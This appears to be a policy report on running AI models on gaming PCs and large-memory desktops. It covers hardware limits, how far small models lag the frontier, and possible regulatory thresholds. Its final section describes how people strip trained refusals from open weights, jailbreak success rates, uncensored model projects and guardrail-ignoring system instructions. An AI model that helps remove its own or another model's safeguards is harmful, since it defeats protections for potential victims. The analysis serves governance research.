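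The working memory, called the KV cache, stores intermediate results for every token in the conversation so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. It grows as the conversation gets longer. Epoch AI assumed 6.6 GiB for a conversation of about 8,000 tokens, or 6,000 words, and another 2 GiB for the software that runs the model. (A GiB is about 7 percent larger than a GB.)

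The RTX 4090's 24 GB is about 22.4 GiB, so a 27-billion-parameter model only just fits:

- Weights: 27 billion × 0.54 bytes ≈ 13.6 GiB.
- Total: 13.6 + 6.6 + 2.0 = 22.2 GiB.

The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, or about 29.8 GiB. Working memory and overhead take up 8.6 GiB, leaving 21.2 GiB for weights, which is enough for a model with about 40 billion parameters.

These limits depend heavily on the length of the conversation. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Epoch AI noted in 2025 that some averaged 20,000 tokens per response. On its assumptions, a response of that length takes 15 GiB of working memory, which would cut the limit to about 11 billion parameters on the RTX 4090 and 25 billion on the RTX 5090.

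Developers have since found ways to use much less working memory. ApX's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B* estimates that this sparse model from the Chinese company Alibaba needs 0.63 GB for 8,000 tokens, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure. The weights take another 17.7 GB and overhead 2.5 GB, for a total of 20.8 GB, so the 35-billion-parameter model fits on a 24 GB card. Meta's Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, saves memory because three of every four layers use only recent text. According to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026), it can handle 128,000 tokens with as little as 1.8 GB of working memory, and its 4-bit weights take about 18 GB. An RTX 5090 or a well-equipped MacBook can therefore run it on a document the length of a book.

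Owners can also compress the weights further. Bartlett (2026), in *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field*, tested a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to 7.2 GB. It ran 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version but got 12 of 47 items right on his test of sorting requests, while the 4-bit version got 19.

Part of the model can also be kept outside the card. Axel Labs, a start-up, ran a 748-billion-parameter model with a single RTX 4090 (*Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090*, 2026), but the machine also needed 468 GiB of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming PC has.

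### How far behind the frontier were these models in 2025?

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long models that fit on a gaming card take to match the frontier. It set a size limit of 28 billion parameters for the period when the RTX 4090 was the top gaming card, and 40 billion once the RTX 5090 replaced it. It then looked for the best open-weight models under each limit and fitted one straight line to their scores over time and another to the scores of frontier models. Its estimate is the average time between the two lines.

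| Measure | What it covers | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 7.4 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.3 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A combination of tests, including the two above | 6.3 months |
| LMArena | Users' votes between two models' answers | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Korean company LG, scored 74 percent on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 percent seven months earlier.

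Epoch AI warned that the lag may be somewhat longer in everyday use, because developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks. The LMArena result fits that warning, since users there ask whatever they like. But small models' LMArena scores were rising by 125 points a year, compared with 80 for frontier models.

The study may also have overstated the lag slightly, because it counted only models whose weights fit entirely on the card, which put sparse models at a disadvantage. Epoch AI expected the lag to shrink modestly if the study included larger models held partly in the PC's ordinary memory.

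Small models catch up quickly partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Meta made Muse Glimmer this way from its larger Muse model, according to Hugging Face (2026). Progress at the frontier therefore also helps small models improve.

### Has the lag held in 2026?

On GPQA-Diamond, the lag was only slightly longer in April 2026. Alibaba reported a score of 86 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, according to the news site The Decoder. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the first model above that level was Grok 4, nine months earlier. Developers' own figures tend to be a little higher than independent ones, so the real lag may have been longer.

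Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In its table, the best model small enough for a gaming card in August 2025 was OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which trailed the frontier by 11 months. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in April 2026, scored 145, a level the frontier had passed 12 months earlier. The margin of error on that score, 142 to 148, is consistent with a lag of 8 to 16 months. Google's Gemma 4 31B, released the same month, scored 142 and was more than 15 months behind.

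Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B followed in August. Local Model Watch's *Qwen 3.8-27Bは実用十分か？* (2026), an article on a Japanese site that covers models for home machines, repeats index scores that a user posted on the forum Hacker News. In those scores, Qwen3.8 27B has 153 points and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier, has 152. But Opus 4.5 was not the best model available when it was released. It only tied with GPT-5, from August 2025, in Epoch AI's table, which uses slightly different scaling, so the lag behind the frontier was probably closer to a year.

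The frontier has advanced since then. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)*, a page on an older model, lists the index's best score as 173, about 20 points above Qwen3.8 27B. The frontier has gained an average of 14 points a year since late 2024, so 20 points is about 17 months of progress. Qwen3.8 27B scores below the frontier's level at the start of 2026, so it is too early to tell how long small models will take to match this year's gains.

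Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, has more recent results, but it keeps making its Intelligence Index harder, so scores are comparable only within one version. Gemma 4 31B, for example, scored 39 in April and 30 in August. Version 5, introduced in October, relies mostly on private test data, which developers cannot easily tune their models for.

Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) covers the models of last spring. In August, Qwen3.8 27B scored 52 on the same company's Intelligence Index (Willison, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, 2026). The newest result is for Qwen4-35B-A3B, which Alibaba released on December 4 and which the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 describes in *35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发* (2026).

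| Model | Parameters | Score | Index version | Closed-weight model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 27 billion | 42 | April 2026 | GPT-5 at medium effort: 42 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 39 | April 2026 | GPT-5 at low effort: 39 |
| Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 35 | August 2026 | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2: 57 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 52 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 20 | Version 5 | GPT-6 Luna: 28 |
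| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 25 | Version 5 | GPT-6 Luna: 28 |

Qwen3.8 27B's tie with GPT-5.6 Luna is impressive because OpenAI had released Luna only a month earlier. But Luna was the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models on Epoch AI's index and was not a frontier model.

Qwen4-35B-A3B has 35 billion main parameters, plus a 20-billion-parameter lookup module that can stay on the computer's solid-state drive. A 3-bit version needs 18 GB of memory and 20 GB of drive space, so a MacBook Air with 24 GB of memory can run it. One user got 123 tokens per second from a 4-bit version on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020.

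Some argue that governments can leave personal devices alone because new dangers appear first in frontier models. These results suggest that a dangerous ability would reach gaming cards about a year later, if it spreads as quickly as general ability does. Particular skills, such as hacking, may spread faster or more slowly.

### Do small models fall further behind on long tasks?

Many of the more serious uses of AI involve agents, models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Small models have had mixed results in tests of this kind of work, which might be especially hard for them because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows.

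In April, Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at medium effort on agent tasks, 55 points to 46. It was much weaker at recalling facts, scoring −42 to GPT-5's −10 on a test that penalizes wrong answers. Artificial Analysis links this weakness to size, since a model with fewer parameters can store less knowledge. It adds that longer reasoning alone cannot make up for this. It may help if the owner lets the model look facts up online.

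Results also vary between models of similar size. Artificial Analysis rated Muse Glimmer at 953 on realistic office tasks, below the human baseline of 1,000, while the slightly smaller Qwen3.6 27B reached 1,141. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it didn't know, was 82 percent for Muse Glimmer and 49 percent for the Qwen model.

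A small model can beat a much larger one on one programming test and lose to it on another. According to Alibaba figures reported by 智东西, Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B scored 61.8 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, while the company's much larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next scored 58.7. On FrontierCode, another software engineering test, the smaller model scored 16.1 and the larger one scored 27.1.

People who use these models for work often complain about reliability. Ellis, who runs a small software company, wrote in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool* (2026) that his local models had paid for their graphics card within two or three months, but that he couldn't trust them to work unsupervised. They got stuck in endless loops and made things up, especially when he compressed them to fit a consumer card. He wrote in June, before Qwen3.8 came out, but some users quoted by Local Model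 Watch describe similar loops in Qwen3.8 27B. Others in the same discussion found local models far behind the frontier in specialist engineering, such as designing radio systems. But the blogger who started the discussion said Qwen3.8 27B could handle nearly all his work and that he had cut back on cloud subscriptions.

A newer model, Inkling 2 Mini from the US company Thinking Machines, shows how benchmarks can mislead. Botmonster Tech's *Can Inkling 2 Mini replace Qwen 27B for local coding?* (2026) reports that Inkling beat Qwen3.8 27B on most published coding benchmarks. But in the first independent test of real coding work, Inkling read the code and didn't edit any files.

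Long reasoning also takes time on home hardware. In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, Willison (2026) describes running the model on a high-end laptop and a small desktop computer. At first it used up its 8,192-token limit on reasoning, even for trivial questions. After he raised the limit, it took 21 minutes to draw a pelican on a bicycle. It wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of output, at about 20 tokens per second.

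Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* gives an average time of 28.8 minutes per task on its index, at a cloud speed of 64 tokens per second. At Willison's speed, the average task would take about an hour and a half. The owner can shorten this by reducing the reasoning effort, but the model's score drops from 20 to 16 at the low setting and to 10 with reasoning switched off.

### What can a phone run?

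On a phone, a model has to share memory with the operating system and apps. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters takes up about 2.2 GB and one with 9 billion takes up about 4.9 GB. Both would fit in the 12 GB of an iPhone 18 Pro, but the larger one would leave less room for everything else.

Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives scores from March for four models in this range:

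| Model | Index score, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 27 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 16 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 9 |

The following month, Qwen3.5 27B scored 42 and the frontier was at 57, so the 4-billion-parameter model had less than half the frontier's score. But phone-sized models are improving quickly too. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, which Google released in March 2025, needs a gaming card and scored only 10. A year later, a model with less than a billion parameters nearly matched it. The comparison somewhat favors the newer model, because Gemma 3 does not reason at length before answering.

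That reasoning is less practical on a phone. The 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models each generated more than 200 million tokens to complete the index, about twice as many as Qwen3.5 27B, so a phone's owner would wait longer and the answer would be worse.

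## Do large-memory desktop machines erase the line between consumer and data-center hardware?

Large-memory desktops erase much of the line between consumer and data-center hardware for running models, but the line is as clear as before for training them. The DGX Spark, a desktop computer that costs less than $5,000, has more memory than an H100 and can hold a compressed model with 320 billion parameters. But NVIDIA rates it at less than a third of the speed of the RTX 5090 gaming card, so a training run that would take the gaming card 4,000 years would take the desktop more than 13,000.

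### Memory, speed and price

The DGX Spark and its rival, AMD's Ryzen AI Halo, are small boxes with 128 GB of unified memory. AMD's next version has 192 GB, and its graphics unit can use up to 160 GB of that, according to StorageReview. HotHardware's *AMD Shows Off Gorgon Halo Ryzen AI Max PRO 400 Series* (2026) reports that AMD says the new chip can run models with more than 300 billion parameters. Apple's Mac Studio offers more memory and reads it faster.

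The DGX Station is far larger and more expensive. It is a tower computer built around a desktop version of one of NVIDIA's data-center chips, and several companies sell it. According to the retailer Thinkmate's page *Pro ET900N G3*, the machine needs only a 20-amp circuit, which many American homes have.

The prices below come from AMD's *Go From Idea to Workflow in Minutes*, NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026), 9to5Mac, and two TechRadar articles, *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* and *Nvidia GB300 DGX station desktop PC goes on sale for almost $91,100*.

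| Machine | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 (for comparison) | 32 GB | 1,800 GB/s | $1,999 at launch |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | 128 GB | about 256 GB/s | $3,999 |
| NVIDIA DGX Spark | 128 GB | 273 GB/s | $4,699 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max chip | up to 128 GB | up to 614 GB/s | from $2,499, more with 128 GB |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra chip | 96 GB | 1,200 GB/s | from $5,499 |
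| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra chip | 512 GB | 1,200 GB/s | from $22,299 |
| DGX Station (Supermicro) | 748 GB in two pools | differs by pool | $92,887 |

An owner can also put several graphics cards in one PC. Osman, who founded a company that helps people run AI on their own hardware, has eight RTX 3090s at home, with 192 GB of memory in total. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) describes a larger machine with eight RTX PRO 6000s, professional cards with 96 GB each.

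The memory in these machines has become much more expensive because manufacturers have moved production to more profitable memory for AI data centers. A 512 GB Mac Studio cost $9,499 in 2025. According to TechRadar, Apple withdrew that option in March 2026 and the 256 GB option by May. When the 512 GB option returned in November, each extra gigabyte cost 3.9 times as much as in 2025. Ordinary computers also became more expensive. Fortune (2026) found that the price of one MacBook Pro rose from $1,699 to $1,999 within a week in June.

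Tom's Hardware reports that the chairman of SK Group, the parent of memory maker SK Hynix, expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, and that no new factory will reach volume production before late 2027. High prices limit who owns these machines for now, but a regulator can't rely on prices staying high.

### Why sparse models suit these machines

Large-memory desktops have plenty of memory but read it slowly. That suits sparse models, which use only their active parameters for each token.

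GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August, has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters belong to 288 groups called experts. For each token, the model uses eight of these, plus one that it always uses. The eight change from token to token, so all the experts have to be in memory.

Such a model can run faster than a much smaller one. Morishige, an engineer at the Japanese company Classmethod, ran GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8 27B on a DGX Spark. GLM wrote 15.2 tokens per second and Qwen wrote 12.4 (Morishige, *I compared Qwen3 8B and GLM Z1 9B Flash across 4 configurations*; the title is a mistranslation). Qwen isn't sparse, so a computer must read all 27 billion of its weights for every token. GLM also had the advantage of heavier compression, at about 3 bits per weight compared with Qwen's 4.

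### How fast can a desktop write?

A simple formula gives the highest speed at which a machine can generate text one token at a time:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

For GLM-5.3-Flash at 3 bits per weight on a DGX Spark:

- Active weights: 18 billion × 3 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 6.75 GB.
- Maximum speed: 273 GB/s ÷ 6.75 GB ≈ 40 tokens per second.

The true limit is probably a little lower, because people who compress models often store the layers that every token uses at higher precision than the rest. If the active weights average 3.5 bits, the maximum falls to 35.

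Measured speeds are less than half of this. The table compares the formula with measurements from *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* (Morishige, 2026) and from the later comparison. The compressed versions come from Unsloth, a company that publishes software and files for running models at home. Their names understate how many bits they use, and the "1-bit" version averages 2.3 bits per weight.

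| Version | Size | Average bits per weight | Maximum tokens per second | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 93 GB | 2.3 | 52 | 18.7 |
| 2-bit | 109 GB | 2.7 | 45 | 17.7 |
| 3-bit | 120 GB | 3.0 | 40 | 15.2 |

The formula leaves out the time the machine takes to unpack the compressed weights, read its working memory and do the calculations. Even so, 15 tokens per second is about 680 words a minute, which is faster than most people read.

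The formula assumes that the machine reads the active weights once per token, but some techniques produce more tokens per reading. In speculative decoding, a small, fast component predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them all at once. *I tried running GLM-5.3-Flash 320B on 2 DGX Spark units* (Morishige) reports that this raised the speed of two linked machines from 14.6 to 26.5 tokens per second. It works best on predictable text such as computer code. A machine can also process several requests together. One DGX Spark running the 2-bit version reached a total of 64 tokens per second when it handled eight requests at a time, though each answer came more slowly.

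By the same formula, the 3-bit version could reach at most 91 tokens per second on a Mac Studio with the M5 Max and 178 on one with the M5 Ultra. A Mac with 256 GB could hold the 200 GB 4-bit version instead.

The machine can also be slow to read a long document. Reading speed depends more on calculation speed than on memory bandwidth, because the machine can process many tokens of a prompt together. With the 3-bit version, a DGX Spark took 15 minutes to read 120,000 tokens, partly because Morishige had to process them in small batches to save memory. Two linked machines with a 4-bit version read 131,000 tokens in 90 seconds.

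### What does compression cost?

Unsloth measures how often a compressed version's first choice for the next token matches the original's. Unsloth's *GLM-5.3-Flash* reports 71 percent agreement for the 1-bit version. The advertised 87 percent for 3 bits is for a version of about 148 GB, which is too big for a 128 GB machine. The 120 GB version fits and scores 82 percent, and the 200 GB version scores about 92 percent.

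Often the model could start a sentence with either "But" or "However" and the choice makes no difference, so a score of 82 percent doesn't mean that 18 percent of the answers are wrong. Even a version that keeps more than 7 bits per weight matches the original only 95 percent of the time.

On a hard task, however, one bad token, such as a wrong file name in a command, can cause failure, and a long task gives the model many chances to produce one. An average also hides the worst cases, so Unsloth reports how far each version's next-token probabilities differ from the original's, with zero meaning they are identical. The 120 GB version averages 0.28, but one token in a thousand scores about 6 or higher.

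Agreement scores don't measure how much ability a compressed model keeps, so tests of complete tasks are more useful. Morishige gave the 2-bit version five programming problems, and its solutions passed all 49 checks. It also fixed three bugs he had planted in a small program. The 3-bit version was no better overall, but these tasks were probably too easy to show the difference. Every version failed a harder task, which was to choose the right tool from more than 40. The 4-bit version failed it on two machines, so heavy compression may not be the cause.

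Z.ai's own results are for the full model, which scored 84.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, with up to 65,536 tokens of output allowed. At 15.2 tokens per second, an answer of that length would take 72 minutes, so a home user with enough memory might still have to wait a long time to get the same performance.

The compression method matters too. Morishige tried two 4-bit versions from different publishers. One garbled up to several Japanese characters per 10,000, and the other none.

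### Where desktop memory runs out

GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, is too big for most of these machines. It has about 750 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Newkirk's *GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model's full weights at 1.51 TB, more than twice the memory of an eight-chip H100 server. A 4-bit version needs about 476 GB and a 2-bit version about 241 GB. Newkirk expected the 2-bit version to generate 3 to 9 tokens per second on an older 256 GB Mac Studio.

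Some owners have linked several machines to run GLM-5.2. A forum post, *GLM-5.2 IQ4_XS on 4× GB10*, describes four computers with the DGX Spark's chip running a 365 GB version at 6.3 tokens per second. noze's *Local inference on DGX Spark* describes a version compressed to 272 GB to fit on three machines. kyuz0's *GLM 5.2 on Dual Strix Halo (256GB)* shows the model running on two AMD desktops, which impressed forum members, though they found it too slow to be practical.

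A single 512 GB Mac Studio can hold the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, but not every open-weight model. Meta's Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters, takes up about 493 GB at 4 bits, not counting working memory. According to TechRadar, Meta's instructions call for two 512 GB Macs or four 256 GB Macs.

But a buyer may not need the largest model for long. GLM-5.3-Flash, released ten weeks after GLM-5.2, has less than half as many parameters but scored higher on the software engineering test DeepSWE (63.4 versus 46.2).

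### Can a rule tell these machines apart?

A rule that covered large-memory desktops but exempted gaming PCs would have to define the difference between them. The table shows six possible definitions. The limits on peak speed and links come from past or present US export controls, and the other numerical limits are illustrative.

| Test | RTX 5090 | DGX Spark | 512 GB Mac Studio | DGX Station |
|---|---|---|---|---|
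| Marketed for data centers | Missed | Missed | Missed | Arguable |
| Peak speed of at least 4,800 TPP | Caught | Missed | Unclear | Caught |
| At least 100 GB of memory | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Memory bandwidth of at least 1,500 GB/s | Caught | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| External links of at least 600 GB/s | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| At least 100 GB and at least 250 GB/s | Missed | Caught | Caught | Caught |

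**Marketing** is the easiest test to avoid, because a company can change its advertising without changing the product. Companies already market the DGX Station as both desktop and data-center hardware. NVIDIA promotes it as "Data Center-Class AI at Your Deskside", while Supermicro (2026) lists its version as a "rack-mountable desktop tower". The test also doesn't cover a machine that its owner has assembled from eight separate cards.

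A test of peak speed ranks these machines in the wrong order. Notebookcheck reports that NVIDIA rates the DGX Spark at 1,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Without the shortcut for skipping zeros, its speed is about half that, which gives a TPP of roughly 2,000. The RTX 5090 scores 6,700 but can't hold GLM-5.3-Flash in its memory. Lowering the limit to 2,000 would catch the DGX Spark along with many more gaming cards, and a manufacturer could respond by slowing the chip and keeping the memory, as NVIDIA did with the RTX 4090D. Apple's announcement gives the M5 Ultra's AI speed only relative to older Macs, so officials would need more data to score it.

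Memory size is the single measure that best matches a machine's ability to hold a large model, but a memory threshold would also cover workstations that people buy for video editing or scientific work. Officials would have to decide whether to count all of a machine's memory or only the part its graphics unit can use, which in AMD's new machine is 160 of 192 GB. They would also have to decide whether to add up the memory of several cards in one PC.

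Manufacturers could stay just under the limit, as the 96 GB Mac Studio already does. Software can also reduce how much memory a model needs. The version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next that Morishige tested takes up 122 GiB, but 48 GiB is a lookup table that can stay on a solid-state drive. With the table there, the model needed 79 GiB of memory (about 85 GB) and ran at 28 tokens per second with speculative decoding.

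A limit on memory bandwidth alone has the same fault as one on peak speed, because gaming cards have higher bandwidth than most large-memory desktops, despite having less memory. Any limit low enough to cover the DGX Spark would also cover the RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. Lower bandwidth slows inference, but sparse models and speculative decoding partly make up for this.

**Links between machines.** The speed of these links comes closest to separating hardware that can train frontier models from hardware that can't. The DGX Station's network connection carries up to 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, a sixth of the 600-gigabyte limit that BIS set in 2022. The DGX Spark's carries a quarter as much as the Station's. Manufacturers can design around a limit on links too, as NVIDIA did in 2022 with the A800, a data-center chip for China whose links ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

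For inference, though, slow links are good enough. A forum post about two linked DGX Sparks, *GLM-5.3-Flash running on 2x DGX Spark (sm_121) day-0*, attributes the limit on generation speed to memory bandwidth. *GLM-5.3-Flash NVFP4 + DFlash2 on 4× DGX Spark (TP4)* reports a peak of 69 tokens per second when writing code on four machines.

A threshold that combines memory size and bandwidth gives the most sensible result in the table. It covers the large-memory desktops and exempts single gaming cards. It also exempts most ordinary PCs, even those with a lot of memory, because their memory is slower. But AMD's 128 GB machine exceeds the bandwidth limit by only about 2 percent, so a small cut in memory speed would exempt it with almost no loss to the buyer. People could also buy two exempt machines and link them.

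Any such definition would need frequent revision as smaller models improve. Osman predicts that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 will run on a single 32 GB RTX 5090 by late 2027. If he is right, a 100 GB limit would then exempt hardware that can run a model as capable as the one the limit was meant to keep off home machines.

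## Which safeguards are lost when a model runs locally?

When a model runs locally, it loses the safeguards that depend on the provider of a hosted service. Only its trained refusals remain, and the person running the model can remove those. This loss affects regulators more than criminal investigators, because a crime committed with a local model can still leave evidence on the criminal's computer and with the victims.

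### A harmful request on a hosted service

Suppose someone asks a model to write emails that impersonate a bank to steal its customers' passwords. On a hosted service, the request comes from an account, so the provider knows something about who sent it. Anthropic also collects identity documents in certain circumstances (Ansari, 2026, *Beyond Training*). According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. Providers also limit how much each account can send. Anthropic's limits range from 50 requests a minute for new customers to 4,000 for large ones.

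A filter, often a separate AI model, may then block the request. If the request gets through, the main model may refuse it because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. Another filter can check the answer before the user sees it. These filters vary between providers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service that app developers must opt into. Google lets app developers adjust its filters for several kinds of harm, but not its filter for child sexual abuse material.

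The provider usually keeps a record of the exchange. Ansari gives default retention periods of 30 days for OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs and 90 days for Google's, though OpenAI lets approved customers opt out. If the provider's staff find misuse, they can slow, suspend or close the account. They can also improve the filters for every user at once, or withdraw the model.

Providers use these powers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes fraud, espionage and surveillance operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that Anthropic also banned accounts over five cases of worrying biological research.

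But hosted safeguards often take effect late. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole a company's AI access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. The account check didn't help because the account belonged to a victim. In another case, a Russian espionage group used Claude at every stage of a campaign that targeted more than 20 organizations.

### The same request at home

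Now suppose the same person downloads an open-weight model and asks it for the same emails on a gaming PC.

| Step on a hosted service | What remains on a personal machine |
|---|---|
| Account | None. The model hub may have a record of the download. |
| Customer check | None. Anyone with the file can run the model. |
| Rate limit | Only the speed of the hardware |
| Request filter | None, unless the owner installs one |
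| Trained refusal | Comes with the weights, but the owner can remove it |
| Output filter | None, unless the owner installs one |
| Log | Whatever the software saves on the owner's disk, where no provider reviews it |
| Ban | None, though police may be able to seize the machine |
| Patch or withdrawal | The developer can release a safer version, but the old copy still works |

When Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, the company said it had added three protections: software that screens risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks (Baptista and Chen, Reuters). Only the training affects the weights, so it is the only one of the three included in a downloaded copy. A company that downloads the model for its staff might set up its own screening and monitoring, but a scammer has no reason to.

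### Removing the refusals

Models learn to refuse requests through training, and further changes to the weights can undo this. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes this point about open-weight models in general in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It separates model-level safeguards, which are part of the weights, from system-level ones such as filters. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used publicly known tricks to get around its refusals. But it warned that people who host such a model themselves can circumvent its safeguards "regardless of their robustness". CAISI tested only what users could achieve through prompts, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

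Users don't need to know how to remove refusals, because others have already published thousands of modified models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found that 41 percent of the listings were for models with 3 billion to 8 billion parameters, a size that many laptops can run.

The use of modified models is harder to measure. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that used or recommended one. About 30 new projects appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. An AI classifier labelled 25 percent of the projects explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware, but no person checked its labels. It rated the rest ambiguous, and the largest group overall was general chatbots. Most of these projects probably have few users, since they average only about seven "stars" (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Nobody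 has counted the people who use modified models privately.

Hosting a model doesn't guarantee that it has safeguards, because some hosted services also offer modified models. 10a Labs describes one company that sells access to several. But such a company has customers and a bank account, so a regulator can find it.

The best evidence suggests that models lose little ability when their safeguards are removed. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past that model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the technique. One technique removed the refusals from the weights. According to Wright (2026), in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China*, this cut the model's scores on three refusal tests from about 90 percent to 3, 2 and 12 percent, without significantly reducing its capabilities. Fasano, Fleischer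 and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and keeps its own weights closed.

Removal isn't always so complete. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey in which modified models complied with 74 percent of unsafe requests.

The changes can also affect behavior that has nothing to do with refusals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and modified versions of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen on a financial betting task that neither original refused. The modified Gemma bet on a rise 12 percentage points more often than the original, and the modified Qwen 7 points more often. Both modified models also used fewer words that express uncertainty. The researchers ruled out weaker instruction-following as the cause. A criminal who lets such a model act unsupervised may therefore get overly optimistic decisions, but this would hardly matter for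 writing a scam email.

### How many known controls reach a home PC?

Ansari, a researcher at the University of Chester, lists 20 mechanisms that could govern AI while people are using it. Six monitor use, for example by tracing requests to an account. Seven verify claims, for example about which model produced an answer. The other seven enforce limits and include access controls, output filters and off-switches. Ansari rates 15 of the 20 "currently deployable", meaning that a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially, though it may still fall short of what a regulator would need.

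These ratings come from documentation by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Ansari doesn't rate local use separately, but treats it as a limit on how far the ratings apply. Tracing, access controls, rate limits and regional restrictions need a provider to operate them, so they are lost when a model runs on a home PC. A home user can still run a sandbox, which restricts what an AI agent can do to the computer, but that mainly protects the user.

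Ansari also rates how well each mechanism would work against four kinds of adversary at low, medium and high capability: the developer, the organization that deploys the model, the user, and someone who modifies the model. The mechanisms do best against a low-capability user, where Ansari rates 13 of the 20 adequate.

They do much worse against people who modify models. Ansari rates output filters inadequate once the modifier has medium capability. Sandboxes, off-switches and rules on what an agent may do are partly effective at that level and inadequate against a high-capability modifier. These ratings are deliberately conservative, because how much survives depends on where the control is:

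- **In the weights:** The modifier can remove it.
- **In the software that runs the model:** It can survive, unless the modifier also controls that software.
- **At the provider:** It can survive, unless the modifier also controls the provider's platform.

Home use is much harder to govern than a modified model on a hosted service, where the provider can still filter the answers and close the account. At home, one person controls the weights and the software, and no provider is involved.

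Ansari's results for deployers are similar. None of the 20 mechanisms is adequate against a state that deploys a model, and 17 are inadequate, mostly because a state can run the model on its own machines without a provider's monitoring or filters. Someone with a gaming graphics card and an open-weight model can do the same on a tiny scale.

Nobody would ask a home user for a capability report, in which someone tests a model and publishes the results. Ansari rates these reports as adequate against modifiers at every level, because a new test could reveal that the model had changed, but flags the rating for reconsideration because a modifier could refuse to run the test or submit a different model.

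The taxonomy is Ansari's own judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and was one point more cautious on the other two. That gives a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, or 0.53 if a one-point disagreement counts as much as a larger one. The second person didn't rate the mechanisms against adversaries, so those ratings are Ansari's alone. The conclusion about home PCs doesn't depend much on the exact scores, because it follows from who controls the machine.

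For models on consumer machines that no network supervises, Ansari falls back on governing the chips, but chip rules mostly exempt those machines.

### What do regulators lose?

Regulators lose the company that they could order to identify customers, keep records, report incidents or withdraw a model.

Running models locally also makes it much harder to see how people misuse them. Anthropic can describe new kinds of fraud and espionage because it sees them on its own service, and it shares some of what it learns with authorities. Nobody can compile a similar report on the misuse of models that run on home PCs.

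The closest substitute is a scan of the internet. *Silent Brothers* describes one by the security company SentinelLABS and Censys, which specializes in such scans. Over 293 days, the researchers found 175,108 publicly reachable machines running a popular program for local models. At least 201 of them, or about 0.1 percent, used standard instructions telling the model to ignore its guardrails, but the researchers could see these instructions on only some machines. They also couldn't classify the networks of 16 to 19 percent of the machines, depending on the method. SentinelLABS concludes that no central authority could switch all these models off.

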